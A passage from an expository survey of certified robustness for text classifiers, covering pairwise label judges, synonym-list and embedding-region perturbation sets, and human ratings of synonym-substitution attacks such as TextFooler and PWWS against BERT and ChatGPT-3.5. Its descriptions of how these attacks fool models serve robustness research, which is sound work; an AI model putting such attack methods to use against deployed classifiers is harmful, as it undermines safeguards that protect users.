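One of their illustrations shows how weak the condition is. Any two positive inputs have a similarity of at least 0.2, and so do any two negative ones, but the similarity between a positive and a negative input is a random number between −1 and 1. About 40% of these mixed pairs score above 0.2, so a positive input can easily be scored as more similar to a negative input than to another positive one. Although this score is badly misaligned, it meets the condition for every input with a margin of 0.2, and so yields an accurate classifier.

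For a label judge, the link to classification is even tighter. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of texts, and we use it as a label judge by answering "same" whenever it gives both texts the same label. The answer is wrong when the classifier is wrong about exactly one of the two, because two mistakes cancel out. On random pairs this happens in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of cases. Bao and colleagues (2020), in *Pairwise Supervision Can Provably Elicit a Decision Boundary*, proved that we can also go backwards, from the error on pairs to the error on single texts:

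> classifier error = ½ − ½ · √(1 − 2 × pair error).

With a pair error of 9.5%, the formula returns 5%. The result holds up to a swap of the two labels, since a classifier that calls every good review bad and every bad review good gives the same answers about pairs as a perfect classifier. One labelled example will usually reveal a swap. Bao and colleagues show that if the labels are not equally common, knowing which is more common is enough.

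Their theorem covers judges that contain a classifier, but a free-standing label judge can also serve as a classifier if it compares every new text with one fixed labelled example. The resulting classifier errs exactly when the judge does. Averaged over the choice of example, its error rate equals the judge's error rate on random pairs, so at least one example gives an error rate no higher than that.

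All of this applies to two labels. For more labels, Bao and colleagues suggest comparing each label in turn with all the others combined, but they have no theoretical justification for this. *Statistical learnability of smooth boundaries via pairwise binary classification* (2025) also notes that their method of proof works only for two labels.

These results make a version of premise 3 plausible for imperfect judges, since a label judge that is good on average gives us a classifier that is about as good. But both theorems apply to average performance on randomly drawn pairs of inputs, whereas an attacker chooses the edit. Two random film reviews almost never differ only in the word "not". A label judge could therefore ignore that word, do well on random pairs and still give "The plot is good" and "The plot is not good" the same label. Conversely, a judge could be excellent at detecting what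 one small edit does but be unable to compare two unrelated reviews.

### Judging one small edit at a time

The second possibility matters because a certificate only requires someone to judge whether an edited version of x, which may differ from x by a word or two, still has the label of x. It doesn't require comparing unrelated reviews. If this judgment were easier than classification, a judge of modest ability could define good perturbation sets for a much more capable model.

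In a task with two labels, an exact judge of small edits turns out to be enough to build a perfect classifier. The argument for this is our own reasoning and not a result from the literature. Suppose a label judge is always right about edits of a single word and can do nothing else. Take one labelled example and turn it into the text we want to classify, one word at a time. After each step, ask the judge whether the label has changed. Every change flips the label from positive to negative or back, so we only have to count the changes:

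> "The plot is good." → "The plot is not good." → "The plot is not bad."

The judge reports a change at the first arrow and another at the second. Two changes restore the original label, so "The plot is not bad." is positive. After an odd number of changes, the text would be negative. If each text along the way has one of the two labels, we can classify a review of any length by starting from a single labelled example, making enough tiny edits and counting the changes. In this setting, judging tiny edits exactly is therefore no easier than classifying whole reviews.

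The count stops working with three labels. Let the task include "neutral", and compare two chains:

> "The plot is good." → "The plot is average." → "The plot is bad."
>
> "The plot is good." → "The plot is average." → "The plot is great."

Both contain two changes, but one ends in a negative review and the other in a positive one. The judge reports only that the label has changed, not what it has changed to. The same difference arises in networks of friends and enemies. As *Reflections on Studying Signed Networks* recounts, Cartwright and Harary proved in 1956 that a "balanced" network in which every two people are either friends or enemies splits into two camps, with friends inside each camp and enemies across them. An enemy's enemy must then be a friend. Davis pointed out in 1967 that some groups split into more than two hostile camps, and then three people can all be enemies of one another.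 Likewise, with three possible labels, if a text's label differs from its neighbour's and the neighbour's differs from the original's, the text's label may or may not match the original's.

Unlabelable texts cause the same trouble in a two-label task, because ⊥ acts as a third label. If we delete the last word of "The plot is good.", we get the fragment "The plot is." Adding "bad" then gives a negative review and adding "great" gives a positive one, each two changes from the original. Here we can avoid the fragment by replacing "good" directly. In a long review, changing one word at a time will often produce nonsense at some step, and we have no guarantee that another sequence of changes would avoid it.

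Both problems have a partial remedy. Given one labelled example of each class, one can search for a chain of small edits that connects a text to one of the examples without ever changing the label. If the chain leads to the positive example, the text is positive, however many labels the task has. This works only if such a chain exists, and finding it could mean trying an astronomical number of sentences. The small-edit judge therefore still holds, in theory, all the information a classifier needs, but nobody could extract it this way in practice.

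The chain argument depends on an exact judge even more than Lemma 4 does, because errors accumulate. If the judge is wrong about 1% of edits, independently, then after a chain of 100 edits the count gives the right label only about 57% of the time, barely better than chance. A judge that gets 99% of small edits right may therefore be far weaker than a good classifier. So in the simplest case, restricting an exact judge to small edits gains nothing, but neither the lemma nor the chain argument rules out a nearly exact judge that is much simpler than the model.

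### Judging labels and judging meanings

The argument so far concerns L(x), but premise 3 concerns M(x). Call any person, rule or model that decides whether two texts mean the same thing a meaning judge. Even a perfect meaning judge cannot replace the label judge in the proof of Lemma 4. If we give it the examples "The plot is good." and "I want my money back." and ask about "Two hours flew by.", it will correctly answer that the new review means the same as neither, but we can't infer the label from that. To classify reviews this way, we would need a labelled example of every meaning a review can have, and the number of possible meanings is unlimited. The chain argument doesn't work for a meaning judge either, because it already fails with three classes.

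A perfect sentiment classifier is a poor judge of meaning, and the reverse is also true. The classifier returns "positive" for both "The plot is good." and "The acting is good.", so the 0–1 distance we build from it is 0, as if the two sentences were paraphrases.

An example from Chen and colleagues shows the gap in a different task, where a classifier decides whether one sentence supports another. The sentence "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" supports "we should have some outdoor activities". Replacing "great" with "bad" changes the first sentence's meaning and makes it sound rather odd, but it still supports the second. A meaning judge should therefore reject an edit that a label judge should accept.

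In some tasks the label is itself a judgment about meaning, so the two kinds of judge are the same. Consider a classifier that decides whether two questions are duplicates, where "duplicate" means that they ask the same thing. To define the harmless rewordings of the first question, somebody must decide whether each reworded version still asks the same thing as the original, which is the classifier's own task. Premise 3 is therefore true almost by definition for this classifier and needs no supporting lemma.

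One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two texts that entail each other say the same thing, so a perfect entailment classifier, run once in each direction, can also serve as a meaning judge. Researchers already use imperfect classifiers this way to check how much a language model's answers differ in meaning. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a procedure in which a program puts two passages in the same group only if a model finds that each entails the other.

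This grouping presupposes that sameness of meaning is transitive, which means that if A says the same as B, and B the same as C, then A says the same as C. Formally it is, as *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) explains, but the verdicts of a real judge are slightly "soft". The judge sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, so its verdicts are not strictly transitive and there is no unique way to sort texts into meanings. *Semantic Uncertainty* reports no noticeable problem from this in practice, where most cases were clear-cut. An attacker might look for the unclear ones. Suppose a judge tolerates small differences and accepts each step in

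> "The plot is excellent." → "The plot is very good." → "The plot is good." → "The plot is fairly good." → "The plot is passable."

The last sentence is faint praise, and nobody would call it a paraphrase of the first. Human raters would probably have the same difficulty. Every step could pass the rating standard of Morris and colleagues even though the last sentence fails it when compared with the first. M(x) then depends on which sentence we take as x, and there may be no fixed list of meanings that a judge could learn once and apply everywhere.

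People who label texts seldom have this problem to the same degree. They assign each text to one of a short list of labels chosen in advance, without comparing it with other texts. Some reviews are borderline, but the labels do not drift from one text to the next.

For an ordinary task such as sentiment, the case for premise 3 is informal. If M(x) lies inside L(x), an exact meaning judge never approves an edit that changes the label. But it can reject such an edit without working out how the edit affects the label. It may reject "The plot is good for a nap." simply because the sentence adds something that the original did not contain, whereas a label judge has to work out what the addition does to the verdict. The meaning judge has more difficulty with the edits it must accept. It has to accept every idiom, rearrangement and roundabout wording that means the same as the original, and reject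 every near miss. For example, "The plot holds water." praises the logic of the story but leaves open whether the story is any good. A sentiment classifier can label that sentence positive without drawing this distinction. An exact meaning judge is therefore likely to need at least as much knowledge of the language as a sentiment classifier, and probably more, but no theorem like Lemma 4 proves this.

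## What the perturbation sets of text certificates leave out

Nobody has an exact test for whether an edit preserves meaning, so researchers who certify text classifiers define their perturbation sets by simpler rules. Most start from lists of synonyms. Others limit the number of edits or take a region around the sentence's embedding. All of these sets leave out ordinary paraphrases.

### Synonym lists

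Huang and colleagues took their synonyms from PPDB, a public database of paraphrases, and kept only pairs in which both words are the same part of speech. Their attacker may swap up to three words in a sentence from a film review. No test sentence has more than 49 variants with one swap, 674 with up to two, or 5,136 with up to three. These sets are small enough for a computer to try every variant, so a proof saves time but isn't necessary.

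Even the swaps in these sets caused errors. A normally trained classifier labelled 84.8% of unaltered sentences correctly, but only 69.8% of sentences were still labelled correctly under every permitted swap. For example, the label for a review praising "the kind of pigeonhole-resisting romp that hollywood too rarely provides" flipped to negative when "gives" replaced "provides". Training with bound propagation raised accuracy under every permitted swap to 76.5%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences by about three points.

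Jia and colleagues removed the limit on the number of swaps, which gave the median film review 10<sup>31</sup> variants. Ye and colleagues also let the attacker change every word. They built their lists from GloVe, a public collection of word vectors in which words that occur in similar contexts lie close together. Because opposites such as "good" and "bad" also occur in similar contexts, Ye and colleagues first adjusted the vectors with a method that moves known synonyms closer together and known antonyms farther apart. They then counted two words as synonyms if the cosine similarity of their vectors was at least 0.8.

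Their smoothing method also needs a second, longer list for each word, from which it draws the random replacements for the vote. This list holds up to K words that a chain of synonyms connects to the original. The certificate doesn't cover the second list, but its length has a large effect on the results, here for a small convolutional network on film reviews:

| Maximum length of the second list (K) | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
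|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

One swap by the attacker can shift the vote a lot if the list is short, but if the list is very long, the random copies lose too much of the original text. The certificate covers the same set of texts in all three rows, so certified accuracy rose by almost 16 points from the first row to the second without the certificate covering any more paraphrases.

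Ye and colleagues also tested the two earlier methods. On film reviews, the method of Jia and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 79.7% and that of Huang and colleagues 78.7%. On Amazon product reviews, certified accuracy was only 24.9% for Ye and colleagues' method, 14.0% for Jia and colleagues' and 12.4% for Huang and colleagues'. In their conclusion, Ye and colleagues leave attacks that use words outside the lists to future work.

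### A short review with 120 variants

A generous set of synonym lists for "The plot is good." might look like this:

| Original word | Words the attacker may use |
|---|---|
| The | The, This |
| plot | plot, story, storyline, narrative, tale |
| is | is, seems |
| good | good, great, fine, decent, nice, solid |

The attacker chooses one word from each row, so there are 2 × 5 × 2 × 6 = 120 sentences, including the original. Three plain paraphrases are not among them:

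- "It has a good plot."
- "The plot is a good one."
- "The plot works well."

Extending the lists will not bring in the first two, because swapping words one for one never changes the number of words. Every variant of this review has exactly four words. The 10<sup>31</sup> variants of a long review likewise all have the same length and sentence structure as the original. There are so many because the few options for each word multiply, and their number is a poor measure of how much of M(x) the set contains.

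The third paraphrase does have four words. We could admit it by adding "works" to the list for "is" and "well" to the list for "good". But the attacker chooses from each list independently, so the set would also gain "The plot works decent." and "This tale is well." The set would grow from 120 sentences to 210, and only 10 of the 90 new ones would contain "works well". The other 80 would be unwanted mixtures. In general, if a set of this kind contains two sentences that differ in two places, it also contains both mixtures. An idiom or a change of construction usually requires several words to change together, and separate lists cannot express that.

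### Reordering, insertion and deletion

In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) extended randomized smoothing to four kinds of edit: substituting synonyms, reordering words, inserting words and deleting words. They train a separate classifier for each kind and make randomly altered copies of the input to suit it. For deletion, for example, each copy lacks a random selection of words. Each certificate has a radius, measured in a unit that depends on the kind of edit.

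| Edit | What the radius limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | The sum of the substitutes' ranks in the synonym lists | With radius 200, all 50 words of a text can change to their fourth-closest synonyms |
| Reordering | The total number of places by which words move | With radius 100, the moves must add up to less than 100 |
| Insertion | The distance between the vectors of the inserted words and those they displace | See below |
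| Deletion | The number of words removed | With radius 2, any two words can go |

Zhang and colleagues tested two networks on news articles, product reviews and film reviews. With the best noise setting for each combination, certified accuracy averaged 90.2%, compared with 91.2% accuracy for ordinary classifiers on unaltered texts. Certified accuracy here counts every correctly labelled text that gets a certificate, however small its radius, so the high average does not show that the certificates cover most edits a writer might make. Certified accuracy falls as the required radius grows, and beyond a certain radius it drops abruptly to zero.

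An ordinary rewording can easily exceed a certified radius. If a reviewer swaps two neighbouring sentences of ten words each, all 20 words move ten places, for a total of 200, twice the radius in the table. For insertions, Zhang and colleagues calculated that a radius of 2 for BERT covers about 53% of random insertions if the new word comes from the five nearest neighbours of the word it displaces, but only about 11% if it comes from the fifty nearest. The paraphrase "The plot is a good one." inserts "a" and "one", words people choose for grammatical reasons, not because their vectors are close to those of the words they displace.

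The certificates for insertion and deletion also allow some reordering. A deletion certificate with radius 2 could therefore cover "Good plot.", which drops two words and reverses the order of the other two. The method for insertions can handle all four kinds of edit, because each amounts to moving and changing word vectors. Enough deletions and insertions can turn any text into any other, so what such a certificate leaves out depends only on its radius. But as with balls of word edits, a radius large enough to include most paraphrases is likely to include edits that reverse the verdict too.

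Zhang and colleagues exclude attacks that rephrase whole sentences because preserving meaning is difficult in such attacks. This is a reasonable objection to automatic attacks, but it doesn't help an operator whose well-meaning users rephrase sentences without changing the meaning.

### How a certified classifier performs outside its set

A classifier might be robust to edits that its certificate doesn't cover. For instance, training on random synonym swaps could teach it to rely less on individual words in general. Zhang and colleagues tested the method of Ye and colleagues on edits other than synonym swaps, which provides some evidence on this.

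They ran five attack programs against ordinary classifiers and kept only the altered texts that caused an error, so the ordinary classifiers score 0% on them. They then gave these texts to the smoothed classifiers and asked ChatGPT whether each altered text was similar in meaning to its original. The table gives averages over data sets, and the middle column is also averaged over networks.

| Attack | Accuracy of the method of Ye and colleagues | Similar in meaning, according to ChatGPT |
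|---|---|---|
| Swapping synonyms | 86.5% (certified) | 74% |
| Reordering neighbouring words | 80.0% | 59% |
| Inserting synonyms of words already in the text | 71.8% | 83% |
| Inserting words that a language model predicts | 75.7% | 75% |
| Deleting unimportant words | 66.8% | 75% |

Only the first row comes with a guarantee. In the other four, certified accuracy is 0% by definition, and the table gives the share of texts that the classifier labeled correctly. That share is generally higher than a certified one would be, so the true gap between the first row and the rest is probably wider than the table shows.

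Some of the errors may be on texts that are no longer paraphrases, since ChatGPT judged that many altered texts had lost their original meaning. On news articles, the smoothed BERT had a certified accuracy of 93.2% under synonym swaps but labelled only 55.8% correctly after deletions, an error rate of 44.2%. ChatGPT rejected 25% of the news articles altered by deletion. Even if the classifier mislabelled all of those, about 19 errors in every 100 texts would remain on texts that ChatGPT accepted. A similar calculation for film reviews with inserted synonyms, using the smaller of the two networks, leaves about 18. Both figures assume that ChatGPT's rejection rate, which Zhang and colleagues report only by data set, was the same for both networks.

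This is fair evidence that a certificate over synonyms does not protect a classifier against other harmless edits. It is less clear how often such failures would happen in use. The attack programs targeted the ordinary classifiers, and someone who targeted the smoothed one directly would presumably fool it more often. But every text in the test had already fooled one classifier, so ordinary users' paraphrases should be easier to classify. The recovery from 0% also can't all be credited to smoothing, because texts that fool one network often fail to fool another.

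### Word budgets for large language models

The certificates so far apply to classifiers that researchers train themselves. *CluCERT* describes a method for ChatGPT-3.5 that needs only the model's answers. It has four steps:

1. A language model ranks the words of the text by importance, and the method keeps only a fixed number of the most important ones.
2. The method makes many copies of this shortened text. In each, it removes words at random positions and fills the gaps with substitutes, which come mainly from WordNet (a dictionary database that groups words by sense), with additions from word vectors and specialist word lists.
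3. It groups the copies by similarity and discards those outside the largest group.
4. ChatGPT-3.5 labels the remaining copies, and the most common label wins.

The certified d, the number of words that may be replaced, averaged 1.58 for sentences from film reviews and 3.51 for news articles. The guarantee compares texts position by position, so it does not cover paraphrases with a different number of words.

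The count also applies to the shortened text, not the user's original. Changing one word of the original might make the language model rank the other words differently and keep different ones. One edit by the attacker could then change several words of the shortened text and exceed the limit.

There is a further question about whether these certificates are proofs. Suppose the shortened text has n words and each copy keeps s of them. If an attacker changes d words, the chance that a copy keeps at least one changed word is at most

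> Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of n. With n = 10, s = 3 and d = 1, Δ is 0.3. In a task with two labels, *CluCERT* issues a certificate if

> p − γΔ > 0.5,

where p is the winner's share of the vote and γ is the largest possible chance that the label of a copy changes once the copy includes a changed word. The cautious choice is γ = 1. *CluCERT* instead sets γ equal to p, which relies on an assumption that two events are approximately independent. If the winner has 78% of the vote, the cautious choice gives 0.78 − 0.3 = 0.48, and there is no certificate. With γ = 0.78, the result is about 0.55, and there is one.

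The derivation also assumes that a copy that has lost all the changed words looks the same whether it came from the original or the attacker's version. This would be true if the program filled each gap using only the remaining words. But a WordNet synonym depends on the removed word, which the attacker may have changed. For both reasons, the radii in *CluCERT* are better read as estimates than guarantees.

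*CluCERT* also reports tests with two attack programs that alter characters and words. The attacks succeeded in 31% to 41% of cases on film sentences and 27% to 30% on news articles. These tests used a different language model, Vicuna, and the paper doesn't report separate results for edits inside and outside the certified radius. The results show that attacks still work on the defended system, but not that they work because the certified set is narrow.

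### Regions in a space of sentences

A perturbation set defined on sentence embeddings could in principle contain paraphrases that share no words with the original. A sentence embedding E, like the networks that attack programs use to compare texts, maps each sentence to a point in a high-dimensional space, ideally placing sentences with similar meanings close together. Casadio and colleagues keep E fixed, train a small classifier on its output, and use a verifier to prove that the classifier gives the same label at every point of a region. The certificate covers any sentence whose point falls inside the region, so it could cover both "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?", which no synonym list would achieve.

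Casadio and colleagues call this difficulty the "embedding gap". In the mathematical sense, the gap exists because almost none of the points in a region are embeddings of sentences, so a verifier may prove something about infinitely many points that applies to hardly any text. In a broader sense, the term covers errors in E, such as mapping sentences with different meanings to nearby points. Because nobody can invert E, nobody can list the sentences that a region contains.

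The simplest region is a ball or cube of fixed size around the original sentence. Casadio and colleagues compare such regions with regions drawn around sample paraphrases. They take a sentence, generate altered versions, embed them all and enclose the points in a box. A made-up example in two dimensions shows the difference. The original question is at (0, 0), three paraphrases are at (1, 0.2), (2, 0.5) and (4, 1), and an unrelated question is at (1, 3).

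| Region | Paraphrases inside | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 1.5 | 1 of 3 | outside |
| Ball of radius 4.2 | 3 of 3 | inside |
| Box from 0 to 4 across and 0 to 1 upwards | 3 of 3 | outside |

The box does better because it extends in the direction the paraphrases vary. But it still has empty corners, because it allows every pairing of a permitted first number with a permitted second number, much as synonym lists allow every combination of words. The four points lie almost on a straight line, so a box tilted along that line could be far thinner, which is why Casadio and colleagues rotate their boxes. The tightest region of this kind would be the convex hull, the smallest shape that contains all the points and every straight line between them, but computing it precisely is infeasible in so many dimensions.

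They judge a collection of regions by three measures:

- **Verifiability** is the percentage of regions on which the verifier can prove a constant label.
- **Generalisability** describes how well the verified regions capture sentences that nobody used to draw them. They test it by generating new altered sentences and checking whether their points fall inside.
- **Embedding error** describes how far verified regions also contain sentences that belong to another class.

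Generalisability and embedding error correspond to the two sides of the oracle dilemma. A region with low generalisability is too narrow, and one with embedding errors is too broad in a way that forces invariance errors. Verifiability measures neither fault, so a study that reports only the number of verified regions, or only certified accuracy, leaves both unknown. Casadio and colleagues note that earlier work on semantically informed regions had not reported generalisability.

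For balls, Casadio and colleagues found a trade-off between the first two measures. As the balls shrink, the verifier succeeds on more of them, but fewer unseen sentences fall inside. Boxes around sample paraphrases did better than geometric regions on both measures. Because size alone could have explained this, they also compared volumes. They attribute part of the improvement to size and part to the more precise shape.

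Casadio and colleagues also searched each box for the point where the classifier did worst and trained on that point, which generally made more regions verifiable than standard robust training did. Basing the boxes on more sophisticated edits let the verifier prove more regions without reducing generalisability. Marabou, an exact verifier, also succeeded on more regions than tools that rely on approximate bounds. Verification therefore sometimes fails because of the tool, whereas low generalisability is a fault of the region itself.

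One study used two data sets in which a wrong label could have consequences. The first has 6,800 questions and remarks for a chatbot, some of which require it to disclose that it is a machine. The second has 2,917 queries, including 1,417 medical questions that a chatbot might have to recognise to avoid giving advice. The first contains many wordings of nearly the same question, while the medical queries vary widely in meaning.

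The altered sentences came from two language models and from simple rules that introduce typing errors or change, repeat and delete words. Casadio and colleagues asked one of the models, Vicuna, to rephrase each sentence five times. Given "How long will I be contagious?", it could produce "Will I be contagious for long?", which is close in meaning, and "How many years will I be contagious?", which asks something slightly different but is still a medical question. One rule adds a negation. They left it out for the medical data because "pain when straightening knee" would become "no pain when straightening knee" and the right label would be unclear. So the boxes approximate L(x), the edits that keep the label, more closely than M(x).

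Generalisability depends on the programs that generate the test sentences. If these resemble the programs that supplied the samples for the boxes, a high score shows that the boxes contain more edits of the same kind, but it is weak evidence that they contain the wordings real users will choose. The certificate is useful only for sentences that nobody has tried yet, which are the hardest to sample. Once a sentence is available, one can run the classifier on it instead of checking whether its point lies in a verified region.

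Embedding errors are similarly easy to confirm and hard to rule out, because one sentence from another class shows that a region is faulty, but a search that finds none may have missed some. In an example from Casadio and colleagues, the original message is "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", which calls for disclosure. Vicuna rephrased it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about whether the chatbot is human. If the rephrasing is among the samples used to build the box, the box contains it, and a certificate for the box guarantees that the classifier will treat this small talk as a question about the chatbot's identity.

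## What the perturbation sets let in that changes the meaning

The box in which small talk counted as a question about the chatbot's identity contained a sentence that a language model had freely rephrased. Synonym lists also let in changes of meaning, although they look safer because a person can read each entry. This happens partly because a list offers the same substitutes for a word in every sentence.

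### Synonyms for the wrong sense

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example of a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". For "recommend" in the sense of praising something, WordNet lists one synonym, "commend". For the sense of pushing for something, it lists "urge" and "advocate". A program that pools the synonyms for both senses will also produce "I highly urge it". Replacing "plot" with "scheme" likewise changes the meaning unless the plot is a secret plan.

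PWWS, a widely used attack program, pools WordNet's synonyms like this. Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 news items that PWWS had altered until a BERT classifier mislabelled them. They used software to work out the sense of each replaced word, and then sorted the 26,600 swaps:

| Type of swap | Share |
|---|---|
| Synonym for the sense used in the sentence | 20.2% |
| Synonym for a different sense | 75.4% |
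| Another form of the same word | about 4% |

In one of these items, a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood now analysed his "lineage".

Certificates more often take their lists from word vectors, as Ye and colleagues did. Chiang and Lee also studied such lists. For each word that another attack program had replaced, they collected the 30 nearest neighbours among vectors adjusted to push antonyms apart. On average, a list held 0.22 synonyms for the right sense, 1.01 for a wrong sense, 1.55 other forms of the word and about 27 words in none of these groups. The neighbours of "team" included "squad" and "group", but also "appliance", "computers" and "chore". Lists of BERT's 30 best guesses for a blanked-out word were worse, averaging 0.08 synonyms for the right sense.

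A cut-off on cosine similarity, like the 0.8 that Ye and colleagues use, removes some kinds of bad swap much better than others. Chiang and Lee measured how well similarity separates right-sense synonyms from other words, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. The score was 0.98 for antonyms and 0.90 for random common words, but only 0.63 for wrong-sense synonyms. A word has the same vector in every sentence, so its similarity to another word cannot depend on the sense in use. Ye and colleagues' lists therefore probably contain few antonyms, but the cut-off is poor at removing wrong-sense synonyms.

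These percentages depend on software that makes mistakes when assigning senses, and on WordNet, which is a strict standard. A news reader might accept "group" for "team" even if WordNet doesn't list the two as synonyms. Chiang and Lee regard a WordNet entry as a minimum requirement, and note that even a synonym with the right sense can sound wrong with the words around it. The true share of acceptable swaps could therefore be higher or lower than 20%.

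They recommend choosing a word's sense first and using only the synonyms for that sense. This would suit certificates, because a program could do it once for the original text and give the verifier a fixed table, without making the proof harder. But if the program chose the wrong sense, the wrong words would enter the perturbation set and the proof would not reveal the mistake.

### How people rate the edits

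Morris and colleagues asked people whether edits by two attack programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserved the meaning. Both programs use word vectors to choose substitute words. For each program and data set, ten people rated each of 100 edited texts that had fooled a classifier, with the changes highlighted. The average rating was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, well below the 4 that Morris and colleagues require. One edit changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

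They then had people rate pairs of words and pairs of passages, and used the results to set stricter limits for TextFooler. The cosine similarity of two swapped words now had to be at least 0.9, where the original program had accepted 0.5. The similarity of the two passages had to be at least 0.98, and a grammar checker rejected new errors. Average ratings rose to between 3.9 and 4.2, but the program now rarely fooled BERT:

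| Data set | Attack success, original limits | Attack success, stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews of businesses | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Sentences from film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Entailment, first set (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Entailment, second set (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The limit on word similarity mattered most. Removing it and keeping the other two constraints brought the attack's success rate on Yelp back up to 74.6%, whereas removing the grammar checker raised it only from 5.3% to 5.8%.

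The cut-off of 0.8 in the certificates of Ye and colleagues is stricter than the original attack's, but looser than the level at which people agreed, on average, that a swap keeps the meaning. The comparison is rough, because the two groups may not have used identical vectors. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 would let in fewer swaps that change the meaning, but it would also leave out more that keep it. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, object that 0.9 excludes many swaps that people accept.

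Hauser and colleagues showed people single swaps from four attack programs, 100 per program, each in a fragment of about eleven words. Five people rated each swap on a seven-point scale, where 5 means "somewhat agree" that the change preserves the meaning.

| Program | Source of substitutes | Average rating | Swaps rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Nearest word vectors | 3.47 | 24% |
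| PWWS | WordNet | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's guesses | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | BERT's guesses | 1.85 | 3% |

People also rated pairs of words without any context. PWWS scored 3.83, more than a point higher than in context, which is what we would expect if many of its swaps are real synonyms for the wrong sense of the original word.

Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often every swap in an attack is acceptable, treating the swaps as independent. If 24% of TextFooler's swaps are acceptable, the chance that all of them are is about 6% (0.24²) for an attack with two swaps and about 1% for one with three. Averaging over the number of swaps each attack program makes, they concluded that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve the meaning. Swaps are not really independent, and if the acceptable ones tend to occur in the same texts,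 more attacks are acceptable than this calculation suggests. Hauser and colleagues expect that fewer are, because a reader who accepts each of three changes separately may still reject all three together.

Rating meaning was also hard for people. In a trial run, many raters agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence. Hauser and colleagues had to add a note explaining that the question was not whether both words fit the same context, and they rejected raters who failed test pairs.

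Chen and colleagues cite more favourable ratings from earlier studies by the developers of TextFooler and BERT-Attack, in which the edits mostly kept both the meaning and the label. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) report in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* that those studies used two or three raters. The wording of the question also affects ratings. Morris and colleagues note that people asked whether two texts are "similar" tend to say yes when the texts share most of their words, even if the meaning differs. Hauser and colleagues add that raters comparing two long documents may not check the details.

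Newer studies still report conflicting results. In *Q-FAKER* (2025), which uses a language model to generate the edited sentences, four raters found the meaning well preserved. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), human evaluation of edited fact-checking texts found that 7% kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. That attack deleted words and took substitutes from an older kind of language model that fills in blanks, so its result is weak evidence about edits by current chat models.

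### Changed meanings and changed labels

A change of meaning harms a sentiment certificate only if it also changes the label. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured the two separately by surveying 378 people about short reviews that nine attack programs had altered. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated how well the edits preserved the meaning at 2.11 on average. But they gave 71.9% of the altered reviews their original label, compared with 88.8% of the unaltered reviews. Many of the edits therefore fall outside M(x) but inside L(x), so the figure of 96% to 99% from Hauser and colleagues overstates the danger for tasks like sentiment classification.

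For two of the nine programs, people gave the altered text its original label only 55.4% of the time, which is close to chance. The highest rate was 84.2%, for an attack that Dyrmishi and colleagues credit to Jia and colleagues' paper on certified robustness. That rate is not significantly below the one for unaltered reviews, and the attack also had the highest score for meaning, 2.67. This is the best evidence here that word lists made for certificates can mostly keep the label. However, the attack changed at most 20% of the words in a review, whereas the certificate of Jia and colleagues covers changes to any number of them.

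### Edits selected for fooling a model

All these ratings are subject to a selection effect. Attack programs search through many edits and keep the ones that change a classifier's answer. An edit that really turns a positive review negative is likely to be kept, because a good classifier should respond to it. In one example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals", and BERT's label went from positive to negative. This counts as a successful attack, although a reader might also judge the edited text negative.

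Hauser and colleagues found direct signs of such selection. In news articles, the words that TextFooler replaced occurred a median of 736 times in the training data, but their substitutes only 18 times. About 67% of the replaced words were most typical of the article's own topic, compared with 25% of the substitutes. The attack programs also tended to choose substitutes with low similarity to the original. The share of bad edits among successful attacks therefore can't be used to estimate the share in a certified set, which also contains all the edits that don't fool the model. The original TextFooler also uses longer and looser lists of substitutes than Ye and colleagues do.

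But a certificate covers every text in its set, including the worst case. If the lists allow "terribly" for "beautifully" and this swap reverses a review's verdict, a classifier certified on that review must get one of the two versions wrong, because it gives both the same label. A low share of such swaps would reassure someone who tests a classifier on random variants, but it doesn't remove this error.

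It is also unclear whether the typical member of a certified set is harmless. When every word may change, most variants change many words at once, whereas an attack program can stop as soon as the model's predicted label flips. Suppose that 90% of the substitutions on each list are acceptable in context, and that the swaps are independent. A variant with 20 swaps then contains only acceptable ones with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A long review may well keep its verdict despite a few odd words, so far more than 12% of these variants could keep their true label. We cannot estimate how many from the ratings collected so far, because those ratings come from successful attacks rather than random draws from a certified set.

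Edits that change the meaning also affect what a classifier learns. Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on texts with randomly chosen substitutes, then took a vote over its predictions on eight altered copies of each input. This reduced TextFooler's success rate on news articles from 85.0% to 3.9%. They estimated that about 96% of TextFooler's successful attacks on the undefended classifier had changed the meaning, so the defended classifier learned, in large part, to keep its answer when the meaning changes. That is often correct for topic labels, but it may cause invariance errors in tasks where one word can decide the label.

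### Training on synonyms and the response to antonyms

Chen and colleagues suspected that training a model to ignore synonym swaps would also make it ignore swaps that matter, as training on norm balls had done to digit classifiers. To test this, they trained BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same design, using Ye and colleagues' random synonym swaps. After each round of training, they attacked the model in two ways.

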